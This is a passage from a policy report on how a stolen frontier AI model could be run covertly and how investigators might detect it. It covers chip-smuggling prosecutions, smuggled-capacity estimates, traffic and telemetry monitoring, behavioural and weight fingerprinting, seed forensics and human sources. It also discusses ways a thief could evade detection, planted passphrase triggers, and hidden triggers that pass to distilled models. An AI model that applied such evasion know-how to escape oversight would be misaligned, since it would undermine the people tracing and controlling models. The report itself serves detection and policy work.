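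The same November rule removed the only US export classification specific to AI model weights. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025 as part of a wider framework that BIS stopped enforcing four months later. Stealing weights remains a crime under other laws.

### How the known cases came to light

Three recent investigations show how enforcers find diverted chips and how long it takes them. The allegations in all three remain unproven.

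| Case | Alleged or suspected scale | When the chips moved | First known official step | Charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers | 2024 to 2025 | A BIS hold on shipments to the buyer | March 2026 |
| Lui | Over $300 million of servers | 2023 to 2024 | Unclear | September 2026 |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips missing from a count | Imports from 2023 | A BIS investigation from 2024 | None announced by mid-November 2026 |

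In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). One was a senior vice president (Broadband Breakfast, *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China*, 2026). Prosecutors say the men sold servers to an intermediary that passed most of them on to China, and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors.

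According to the indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, the intermediary could not have stored or used the "massive quantities" of servers it was buying. Such a mismatch is a good lead for enforcers, but only a large buyer produces one, because almost any company with a server room could plausibly use a single rack.

BIS had stopped shipments to the intermediary long before the case became public, according to Epoch AI. Enforcers may therefore know about other schemes they have not yet disclosed. But many servers had already shipped before BIS stepped in. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

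The second case is smaller and older. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026) announced the arrest of Greg Lui, who owned a computer company near Los Angeles. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that two shipping firms based in Malaysia paid Lui's company over $176 million from January to October 2024, and that the company allegedly gave false information about end users. Popa (2026), in *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*, adds that the servers first went to Malaysia and Singapore, and that shipping them there required no licence at the time.

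Popa's account gives no hint of what first drew investigators' attention. The payments would have been a strong clue for anyone who had both the bank records and the export filings, since shipping companies don't normally buy servers on that scale. Even so, the charges came about two years after the last payment.

At $70,000 a chip, the $300 million would buy about 4,300 chips, or 60 GB200 racks. The servers in the case were probably of an older generation. Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 of them in one order, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. If each held eight chips comparable to the H100, they would hold about 8,500 chips in total, with the capacity of 47 GB200 racks. Both rack counts are more than twice what a thousand researchers would need for a larger model at medium context.

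Megaspeed was under investigation well before its name was widely known. The US *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) dates the investigation to 2024 and credits "proactive monitoring", but doesn't explain what that involved. BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company in June 2025, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list the same month.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disputed the official account, accusing the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The supply also continued after Nvidia's decision. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes later imports that Bloomberg found.

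Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired a US law firm to lead a census of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police have found no offence but that investigations continue.

These cases moved slowly compared with the useful life of a stolen model. BIS took at least five months, and possibly well over a year, to go from first suspecting Megaspeed to making a visit. An investigation at this pace would probably come too late to stop a thief from using a head start of four to seven months.

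The number of cases is also small. The joint statement reports 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Investigators have good reason to prioritize schemes worth hundreds of millions of dollars over an unexplained purchase of one rack.

### How much smuggling goes undetected

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate that smugglers had moved chips with the capacity of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the AI computing capacity in China.

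One estimate starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI listed a dozen cases from indictments and news reports, together involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and increased it to allow for cases nobody had found. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method starts with the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI used ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. It added an allowance for chips that buyers import directly, which gave a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

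The two medians are close, but both methods give such wide ranges that the ranges would probably overlap anyway. Two earlier estimates provide less independent support than they seem to, because the grey-market method relies heavily on a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents started from the same study.

The weakest part of the first method is its estimate of the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI assumes the share is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly because about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud are detected.

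Even if 25% is right overall, a small buyer's chance of being caught could be much lower. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of cases, so a few very large discoveries could produce that rate even if enforcers missed nearly every small purchase. Small sales do occasionally come to light, and the list includes a student who dealt in six chips. But reporters interviewing Chinese vendors in 2024 found dozens, many selling only a few dozen chips a month, which is about what a small deployment would need.

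The table compares what covert serving would require with Epoch AI's central estimate. It assumes GB200 racks and a model that takes five times as much computation to run as Kimi K2.6.

| Use | Racks | Cost at $70,000 a chip | H100-equivalents | Share of estimated smuggled capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team of 20, long context | 4 to 5 | $20 to 25 million | 700 to 900 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 researchers, medium context | 19 | $96 million | 3,500 | 0.5% |
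| 1,000 researchers, long context | 220 | $1.1 billion | 40,000 | 6% |
| Agents for 10 million workers, medium context | 4,600 | $23 billion | 840,000 | 127% |

Only the last of these would need more chips than smugglers have probably already brought into China. A new purchase of 220 racks would be about the size of the schemes that enforcers have found. The two smaller deployments would go unnoticed in the existing trade, and the uncertainty in the estimate is hundreds of times larger than either.

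### Chips with no known owner

Smuggled chips are only part of what analysts cannot account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong partly to smaller companies it knows of and partly to owners it could not identify.

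Many of the 4.5 million untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that Epoch AI had no reason to study. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A small team needs only about one 72-chip rack, so the uncertainty is thousands of times that amount. Even if better accounting reduced the untraced share from 22% to 1%, 200,000 chips would remain untraced, enough to fill about 2,800 racks.

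An analyst also can't rule out the 15.7 million chips with a known owner, because the owner is often not the user. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Several of them rent chips to many customers. Tracing a chip to Amazon identifies who can check the customer records, which helps once there is a suspect but does little to identify one.

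### Chips the thief already has

These methods can trace chips that were moved illegally, but a thief may not need any such chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had legally imported or made chips with the combined capacity of about 1.2 million H100s, or about 6,600 GB200 racks. Huawei's expected output in 2026 would add the equivalent of another 4,800 racks.

The legal imports include many H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier US rules. China had bought almost $18 billion worth by the time the US restricted them in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as only 220,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 calculates about a seventh as fast as an H100. But the H20 has slightly higher memory bandwidth, which is usually what limits how fast a model generates answers. China's legal stock is therefore better suited to running a stolen model than the count suggests.

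If a Chinese company loads stolen weights onto Nvidia H20s that it bought lawfully, the export records will be complete and correct. If it uses Huawei chips made in China, there may be no export from the United States to record. An export-control officer would have no missing chip to look for in either case. An end-use check, if China allowed one, would confirm that the H20s were in the right building, but the inspector would need access to the software to learn which model they were running.

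A stolen model could also run on chips rented abroad. News reports collected in *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describe Chinese engineers who took hard drives to Malaysia and trained models on Nvidia chips there. Serving models on rented chips is an ordinary business, so a customer who rents a few racks to run a large language model looks like many others. Bresnick (2026) notes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 providers based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model.

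The November rule makes renting riskier for companies based in China, particularly above the four-rack threshold. It also gives data centre operators a strong reason to find out who is behind an account. This may be the most useful thing export controls can do against a stolen model, because operators have contracts, payments and login records that customs officers don't see. However, the rule is only weeks old and covers only customers from the countries it lists.

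### Would insiders notice the missing capacity?

AI chips are scarce in China, which is a reason to expect covert use to attract attention. Bresnick writes that the country can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies. Grey-market buyers may pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Chips serving a stolen model can't do anything else at the same time, so someone in the organisation loses capacity and may ask why.

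The strength of this argument depends on the size of the deployment. The cluster that trained Kimi K3 probably had 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips. Reserving 19 racks would use roughly half to two-thirds of them, which would delay other projects and be hard to hide from the engineers who allocate the machines. One rack would use 2 to 4%, little more than a cluster might lose to repairs in a bad week.

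Large orders can attract attention from outside the company too. One broker's $120 million order for about 2,400 chips triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. But the order appears in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips, so the visit does not seem to have exposed the scheme.

The cost would not deter a government with a serious use for the model. At twice the normal price, one rack would cost about $10 million and 19 about $190 million. A state that could steal the weights could probably afford either. A criminal group might find even one rack expensive, and would have more reason to rent chips.

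Chip scarcity gives the least protection when the thief is an AI company that already runs open models for its own staff. The company could replace one of those models with the stolen one on the same chips. If the stolen model needed about as much computation, the company would not have to buy hardware or take capacity from other projects. The engineers who maintain the serving software might notice an unfamiliar model, but the people who allocate the chips would see no change.

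## Recognising the stolen model from traffic, outputs or weights

When an organisation loads a stolen model onto chips it already runs, only the file in the chips' memory and the text they produce change. An analyst who has found the right site still needs evidence about the file or the text to show that the model is stolen. Network traffic is the easiest evidence to collect, because an analyst can record it from outside the site. The analyst must be able to query the model to compare its answers with the original's, and needs a copy of the file to compare the weights.

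### Network traffic

Someone who can tap the lines into a building can measure how much data passes, when, and between which addresses. Serving a language model produces little data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe a defence against weight theft that relies on this. Because weights are much larger than text, a cap on outgoing data slows a thief without disturbing customers.

The same contrast makes a serving site hard to notice. A token is about four bytes of text, so the 463,000 tokens per second generated for a thousand researchers come to about 15 megabits per second, roughly what three people use to stream high-definition video. With 25 input tokens for each output token, the incoming text adds at most 370 megabits per second, which one fast business connection can carry. Message headers and formatting would increase both figures. A team of 20 would receive about 0.3 megabits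 per second.

The largest transfer might be the weights. A 5 TB file contains as much data as the thousand researchers' output for a month, or the small team's for more than four years. But it needs to arrive only once, probably before anyone suspects the site.

The timing of network traffic can reveal more than its volume. Most services send the text as the model writes it, so a reply travels as a steady series of small packets. Encryption hides what the packets contain but not their size or timing. An analyst could estimate how many conversations are running, how fast the model writes and when its users work. These estimates could show that a building with no declared purpose is serving a language model.

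A tap outside the organisation's network could not show which model was in use. Only the user's device and the server hold the keys to an encrypted connection, so the tap could not read the prompts or answers, and an open model serving the same number of people would produce much the same traffic pattern. If the users are the organisation's own staff, the prompts and answers may never leave its private network. The tap would then pick up little beyond the web pages and software that AI agents fetch, which look like ordinary office traffic.

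An inspector with the operator's cooperation could learn far more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international agreement under which taps are placed on every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. Each tap computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the data changes. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and check that it matches.

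An auditor could use such records to detect an undeclared model by rerunning a sample of requests on the model the operator had declared. Inference software gives exactly repeatable results when the weights, chips, software and settings are the same, so different answers would mean that the operator had been running something else. A state using a stolen model at a secret site would not let anyone install the taps.

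### Comparing the model's answers

Models differ in how often they give particular answers. If asked 100 times to name an animal, one model may answer "elephant" 80 times and another 20 times. Behavioural fingerprinting collects many such answers from a suspect service and compares them with those of a known model.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) tested how little text this takes by sending about 326,000 requests to 165 models through a commercial service and keeping one token from each reply. The requests used ten tasks in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and collecting the data cost less than $35.

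To compare two models, the study used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If P and Q are the two models' probabilities for each possible answer, M is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities predicts another, then:

divergence = ½ KL(P from M) + ½ KL(Q from M)

With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for models with identical habits and 1 for models that never give the same answer. It is 0.28 for the two models with different habits about elephants, if all other animals are counted as a single answer.

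The tester then has to choose how small the divergence must be to count as a match. Lowering this threshold means accepting fewer unrelated models but rejecting more true copies. *One Token Is Enough* reports an error rate of 7.3% with the full set of questions and 10.6% with about 120, at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally common.

A test with a 7.3% error rate can support an existing suspicion, but it isn't accurate enough to find the stolen model by screening many services. If one service in 100 ran the stolen model, the test would probably flag it, along with about seven others. A flagged service would then have only an 11% chance of running the stolen model. If other evidence had already put that chance at 50%, a match would raise it to about 93%.

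These error rates may be too optimistic for a stolen copy on unfamiliar equipment. The study also compared services that offered the same model under the same name, and in 10 of 34 pairs the answers differed enough to seem to come from different models. Some providers may have been serving a compressed version or a different model. The way a provider runs a model can also change its answers a great deal. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Epoch AI in which the open model GLM-4.6 scored from about 0% to 85% on the same science questions, depending on the provider.

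A thief may also fine-tune the model (train it a little further for a particular job). *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) says that a model's origin is hard to establish after further training or after quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Several newer methods therefore look for patterns of behaviour that survive such changes. *Stemma* (2026) restricts answers to a fixed set of options, so that differences in wording don't matter, and examines how the model divides questions among those options. It reports separating related from unrelated models better than earlier methods do.

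*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by how it refuses harmful requests, and reports that this pattern stays stable in models derived from the original. The pattern may survive ordinary fine-tuning, but it is a doubtful basis for recognising a stolen model, because a thief who wants help with weapons has a strong reason to remove the refusals.

Before any theft, a developer can also plant a fingerprint in the model, such as the secret passphrase Banerjee suggested. Researchers have put 24,576 such fingerprints into an open model with eight billion parameters without making it less useful, and the fingerprints persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. Correct responses to even a few secret phrases would be much stronger evidence than a general resemblance.

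All of these methods require a tester to question the model or obtain enough of its answers, which is easy with a public service but not with a private one serving an intelligence unit. The tester also needs the original model for comparison, which only the developer has if the model was never released.

### Theft or imitation

A suspect model can also resemble the original because its developer trained it on the original's answers, a process called distillation. The more closely the distilled model reproduces the original's behaviour, the more likely a behavioural test is to report a match.

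Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

Public accusations don't always distinguish theft from distillation. In July 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling US models on a large scale to build Kimi K3. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) described this as "stealing and secretly copying" Claude Fable 5, which readers could easily take to mean that Moonshot had the weights. Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence even of distillation, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

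A planted passphrase can help to show whether a model is stolen or an imitation, because an imitator who never saw the phrase would not normally learn the response to it. The test is not conclusive, since experimenters have built hidden triggers that pass from a model to its imitation. The weights are better evidence because an imitator trains its own.

### Comparing two sets of weights

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that tests with access to the weights are considerably more reliable than tests that use only the model's answers, because answers vary from one request to the next. In the simplest case, the developer compares the suspect file with its own and finds identical weights.

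A fine-tuned copy is almost as easy to recognise, because fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly. The developer can line up the two files and calculate the correlation between their weights, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated numbers. For n pairs of unrelated numbers, chance produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. With a million weights, that is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.05 would be 50 standard deviations from zero. Unrelated models still share some structure, so the threshold should be higher than this formula implies, but a copy's correlation would normally be well above it.

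Recognising a stolen model is much harder without a particular original to compare it with. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's ancestry remains visible after another company has trained it further and released it under a new name. The paper studied Nvidia's Nemotron family because Nvidia documents where each model came from. Nvidia built some Nemotron models on weights from Alibaba's Qwen family, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own.

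The study used two tools to find each model's nearest neighbours. One, from the network company Cisco, combined five measurements of the weights into a similarity score and found the 15 nearest in a catalogue of 184 models. The other, from the company VAIL, fed fixed text to each model, analysed the scores the model gave to possible next tokens, and found the 100 nearest in a catalogue of 1,159. The table gives the average share of Qwen models among the neighbours.

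| Nemotron models by origin | Qwen share, comparing weights | Qwen share, comparing behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Built on Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Built on Nvidia's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Built on Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Expected by chance | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the groups in the documented order, and randomly shuffling the models almost never produced such a clear ordering. But the groups differed only on average. In the weight comparison, a typical Qwen-based model had about three Qwen neighbours out of 15, compared with about two expected by chance. Individual shares ranged from 7% to 33% both for the Qwen-based models and for those built on Nvidia's own weights, so an investigator could not use the share of neighbours to decide where any single model came from.

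The middle row of the table may show imitation without theft. Models built on Nvidia's own weights were no closer to Qwen than chance when Cisco's tool compared weights, but they were closer than chance when VAIL's tool compared behaviour. Nvidia used Qwen models to generate some of its training data, so these models may have picked up Qwen's behaviour without inheriting its weights. Chang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but say they can't rule out others, such as differences between the two catalogues.

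They also warn that similarity alone, even between weights, doesn't prove that one model descends from another. Under the definition they use, proof requires official documentation, verification of the saved model files or an authoritative outside analysis. A developer that holds both models' files can verify them, but an outsider with only a catalogue of open models can't, because the catalogue won't include the original of the stolen model.

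### Traces of the starting values

Weights can also contain evidence of how their maker created them. Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, used such evidence to identify the chips in its study of Chinese training runs. The method works as follows:

1. Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers. They come from a formula that always gives the same sequence for the same starting input, called the seed.
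2. The chip divides this job among thousands of parallel workers called threads. A large job uses 2,048 threads for each processor core. An H100 with 132 cores therefore uses 270,336 threads, a B200 with 148 cores uses 303,104, and a GB200 with 152 cores uses 311,296.
3. The threads take turns along the row of weights, so the number of threads determines where each number lands.
4. Training then changes most of the weights. Some keep almost exactly their starting values, such as those for tokens that never appeared in the training text. Others keep a faint statistical link to where they began.
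5. The researchers try different seeds and thread counts and keep the combination that best reproduces the surviving values. They then test it, without adjustment, on weights they had left out of the search.

*What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains the third step with an analogy of people writing numbers in boxes. With 48 writers, the first fills boxes 1, 49 and 97. With 40, the same writer fills boxes 1, 41 and 81. The numbers are the same but land in different boxes, so their positions show how many writers there were.

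Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations, enough to produce some good matches by luck. It measured each match in sigma, or standard deviations above what random numbers would give. The best of N lucky matches should reach roughly √(2 ln N) sigma, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion, close to the 8 that Unemployment Labs gives. The strongest evidence for each of the six models it linked to Blackwell chips ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

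A high sigma doesn't show that the researchers interpreted the pattern correctly, so they also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Its result matched the disclosed hardware every time. On its own, this is encouraging but not conclusive, because a method that misread one model in eight would still get all 24 right about 4% of the time. More test cases are hard to find. Ríos and colleagues found no public sign of the training chips for over 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded open models.

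Checks on real chips are more convincing. Darth Sahara (2026), in *В 6 китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*, reports that a Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit, while an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. All 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3 matched on a rented GB200.

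An AMD chip, the MI300X, can produce the same patterns as Nvidia's chips if someone sets it to use 148 or 152 of its cores. Unemployment Labs could tell the two makers' chips apart because they round some calculations differently. According to Owen, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 377 surviving values where the makers' results differ, of which 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, although a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way to produce the pattern on AMD chips.

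The method identifies only the chips that created the starting values, and it shows neither where they were nor who owned them.

### What a stolen copy would carry

Unemployment Labs did not study theft, so applying its method to a stolen model is an inference. Copying a model doesn't change its weights, so a stolen copy should carry the same traces of their starting values as the original. A model distilled from the original should lack those traces, because its maker started from different values.

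Two findings suggest that the traces would survive further training. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and may be the same model with extra training. Kimi K2.7-Code still carries the traces of Moonshot's older weights, which were made on Hopper chips (the generation before Blackwell), but a small part of it matches Blackwell. Moonshot seems to have added something new to an old model. Other researchers have also identified models by biases that come from their random starting values and last through training.

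The victim would have an easier task than Unemployment Labs had. A developer with good records knows its own seed and hardware, so it can test one combination instead of 6 trillion, and even a 5 sigma match would be very unlikely to be chance. The developer could also convince outsiders without showing them the whole model, by giving an independent laboratory the seed and the layout so that it could regenerate the starting values and look for them in the suspect file.

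A matching seed alone would not show that a model was stolen. The trained weights would have to agree too, because engineers often pick simple seeds such as 42, and two companies with similar software, hardware and model designs could start from some of the same values by coincidence. The published results also cover models initialised on Nvidia chips, while Google trains on its own chips and Anthropic uses chips from several makers. A developer using other hardware would have to reproduce its own initialisation procedure or compare the two weight files directly.

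Even a perfect match would give no information about the chips now running the model, because serving reads the weights without changing them. If a thief ran an American model on Huawei chips, the traces in the weights would still match the American developer's hardware. The model's answers are better evidence of which chips are in use. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding slightly, and Ríos and colleagues note that the resulting differences in output can identify the hardware.

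All of this depends on getting the file, which investigators could do if the thief published the model, police seized the machines or an insider supplied a copy. They can't extract it from outside a building or from encrypted traffic.

### Readings from the chips themselves

Someone with access to a machine can tell what kind of work it is doing without seeing the model file. Nvidia chips constantly report telemetry, such as their power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

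One program distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labelled about 3% of those other workloads as training. Training stands out partly because it uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. The program was less reliable against some unfamiliar attempts to disguise training.

The 98.2% figure is less useful for finding a stolen model, because the program puts inference in the same category as mining and rendering. A thief would be expected to produce the same "not training" result as millions of innocent users. The electrical current sensor that Gargiulo and Kulp tested separates inference from other work, but it needs physical access to the chip.

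More detailed readings can identify the type of workload more precisely. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier system, WAVE, that distinguished families of inference work with 87 to 93% accuracy. It made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long, which rules out continuous monitoring. A family of similar workloads is also much broader than a particular set of weights.

An operator who controls the machines could falsify the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring an unwilling operator would require chips with protected sensors, signed reports and verified monitoring software. A state running a stolen model in its own data centre has no reason to accept such equipment.

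A cloud company is in a better position because it controls the machines its customers rent. If a customer claimed to be training a small scientific model but readings from those machines showed no training for weeks, the company would have reason to ask questions. A customer who openly said it was serving a language model would not raise that suspicion.

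## Human sources, intercepted communications and past hidden programmes

Sensors outside a building can't show whose model is running inside, but some of the people involved will know. One of them might tell an investigator, or discuss the work in a message that an intelligence agency intercepts. A single well-placed witness could reveal the site, the chips, the model and the theft. But nobody can count on such a witness coming forward, and a small operation has few potential witnesses.

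### How many people could talk

Satellite images are less useful for smaller sites, whereas a witness can describe one rack in a back room as accurately as a whole campus. However, smaller sites have fewer witnesses. Koopmanschap and Barten note that they employ fewer people and have a lower public profile.

Training a frontier model takes hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues found that developers' papers listed 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The developers defined contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out people such as data centre builders and suppliers. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for covert use of a finished model. As a rough guess, it might involve 40 people, made up of 20 users, a few engineers, their managers and the hackers who stole the model.

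A deployment for 1,000 researchers has no such advantage, since its users alone outnumber the contributors named for GPT-4 or Llama 3.

If each person has the same small chance p of leaking the secret in a year, and n people keep it for t years, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

Nobody has measured p for this kind of work, so the table uses two invented values to show how much the number of people matters over half a year.

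| People who know | If p is 0.1% a year | If p is 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 2% | 18% |
| 300 | 14% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 39% | over 99% |

The bottom row is probably too high for a research programme, because most of the 1,000 researchers might know only that their employer had given them a very good model. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but a state can choose loyal staff and watch them. Baker and colleagues say that every method that relies on people is weak against small, well-vetted and closely watched groups. They add that AI could shrink these groups further by taking over engineering work.

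### Who would know what

| People | What they could reveal | What they might not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hackers and their service | Who lost the weights, when, and who received them | Where the model runs |
| Officials who approved the project | Its purpose, and which organisations take part | Technical details |
| Engineers who run the model | The file, the chips, the location and the number of users | How their employer got the file |
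| Users | What the model can do and what they use it for | That it is stolen, and where it runs |
| Suppliers, builders and finance staff | The address, the equipment and the payments | Anything about the model |

The engineers are probably the best human sources. Even if nobody told them about the theft, they would notice that their organisation had a finished frontier model but had never trained one. A user would know less, but could pass the model's answers to the developer for testing or try the developer's secret phrase on the model.

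The bottom row matters only if the project needs new equipment. Baker and colleagues list the staff who would know about a treaty violation. For a hidden data centre, the list includes construction crews, suppliers and procurement staff. For undeclared work at a known data centre, it is mainly the engineers, the officials who ordered the work and the people who manage the machines. The second list applies to a thief who already owns enough chips.

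Intercepted communications can reveal the same facts without an informant. Tapping an encrypted line reveals little, but an agency with access to a phone or computer at either end can read the messages. If the agency gained access to the servers running the model, it might copy part of the model for the developer to compare with the original. A match would be about the strongest evidence available.

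An agency first has to decide whom to watch. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests starting with the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden research, as agencies have done when searching for secret weapons programmes. Financial records might then reveal unusual hiring or chip rentals. The paper also proposes sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a covert project and chip owners willing to rent to one. All of this is easier once a developer has reported a theft.

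*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will flood technical intelligence with noise and disinformation, which would make human sources more important. But if counterintelligence services can use AI to predict where officers will carry out operations, as the article warns, human sources may also become harder to run.

### The evidence on whistleblowers and interviews

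Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible and think governments could have them ready in under a year. The rating is their own judgement of how easily governments could set up these programmes, not of how many violations the programmes would uncover. They also say it is unclear how well whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work would reveal forbidden projects if frontier AI development came to need little computing power.

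Baker and colleagues also describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear, even for projects that use thousands of chips for months, which is a far larger scale than a single rack.

Their proposals for whistleblowing also depend on the suspect's cooperation. Ordinary tools for secure communication don't protect someone whose employer films the room or controls the computer. They therefore suggest that employees regularly visit a building guarded by the inspectors, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. A state using a stolen model would be very unlikely to send its staff there. Without such visits, a whistleblower has to act alone and at much greater risk.

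Interviews can expose covert use only if people contradict one another or lie badly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes funding better lie detectors, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend them because governments could easily abuse the technology.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that people on secret AI projects may speak up because they fear the technology. This is plausible but untested, and it applies more to a team building a more dangerous model than to one using a model that already exists. The paper also considers paying informants, but notes that other states may see this as paying their citizens to defect.

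The firmest evidence comes from other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their tips. It paid them $600 million in 2023, from which Baker and colleagues infer that their tips contributed to about $2 billion or more in fines. Insiders do report wrongdoing when the law protects and rewards them, but an engineer in a foreign intelligence service has no such protection.

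*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers it studied seem to have acted for moral reasons, often alongside other motives, and that only 13% reported anonymously. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Four of the 30 received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies.

The study drew its cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so it can't show how many people saw wrongdoing and kept silent. Its finding about motives is also discouraging for anyone relying on whistleblowers for detection, because someone who believes that stealing a rival's model serves their country has no moral reason to report it.

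Human sources can also give false information. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US officials relied on an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons and later admitted that he had made them up. Rewards can encourage false reports too, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm the allegation independently.

### The official claim about DeepSeek

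In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest, still unreleased model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to ship to China. According to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, the official said the chips were probably in a cluster at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official declined to say how the government had obtained this information.

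The official was probably right about the chips. Later forensic work found traces of Blackwell in the weights of DeepSeek's V4-Flash model, though the official had not publicly named the model they meant. No similar evidence has confirmed the location.

The case suggests that the US government can learn what equipment a Chinese AI company uses before outsiders have a model to examine. The information could have come from an employee or an intercepted message, but it could also have come from a chip dealer or shipping records. Part of the claim was already public, because news organisations had reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips.

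One success doesn't show how often agencies fail, because governments rarely announce what they missed. They also choose which successes to publicise, and this claim came while Washington was arguing over chip sales to China. DeepSeek is one of the most closely watched AI companies in the world, and a small unit inside an intelligence service would be a much harder target. The official's claim concerned only the company's hardware, not whose weights it was running.

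### Hidden nuclear programmes

Secret nuclear programmes are the best-documented attempts by states to hide large technical projects. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker describes how whistleblowers, spies and careless accomplices have helped expose violations. Agencies have also monitored trade in nuclear equipment and have intercepted shipments.

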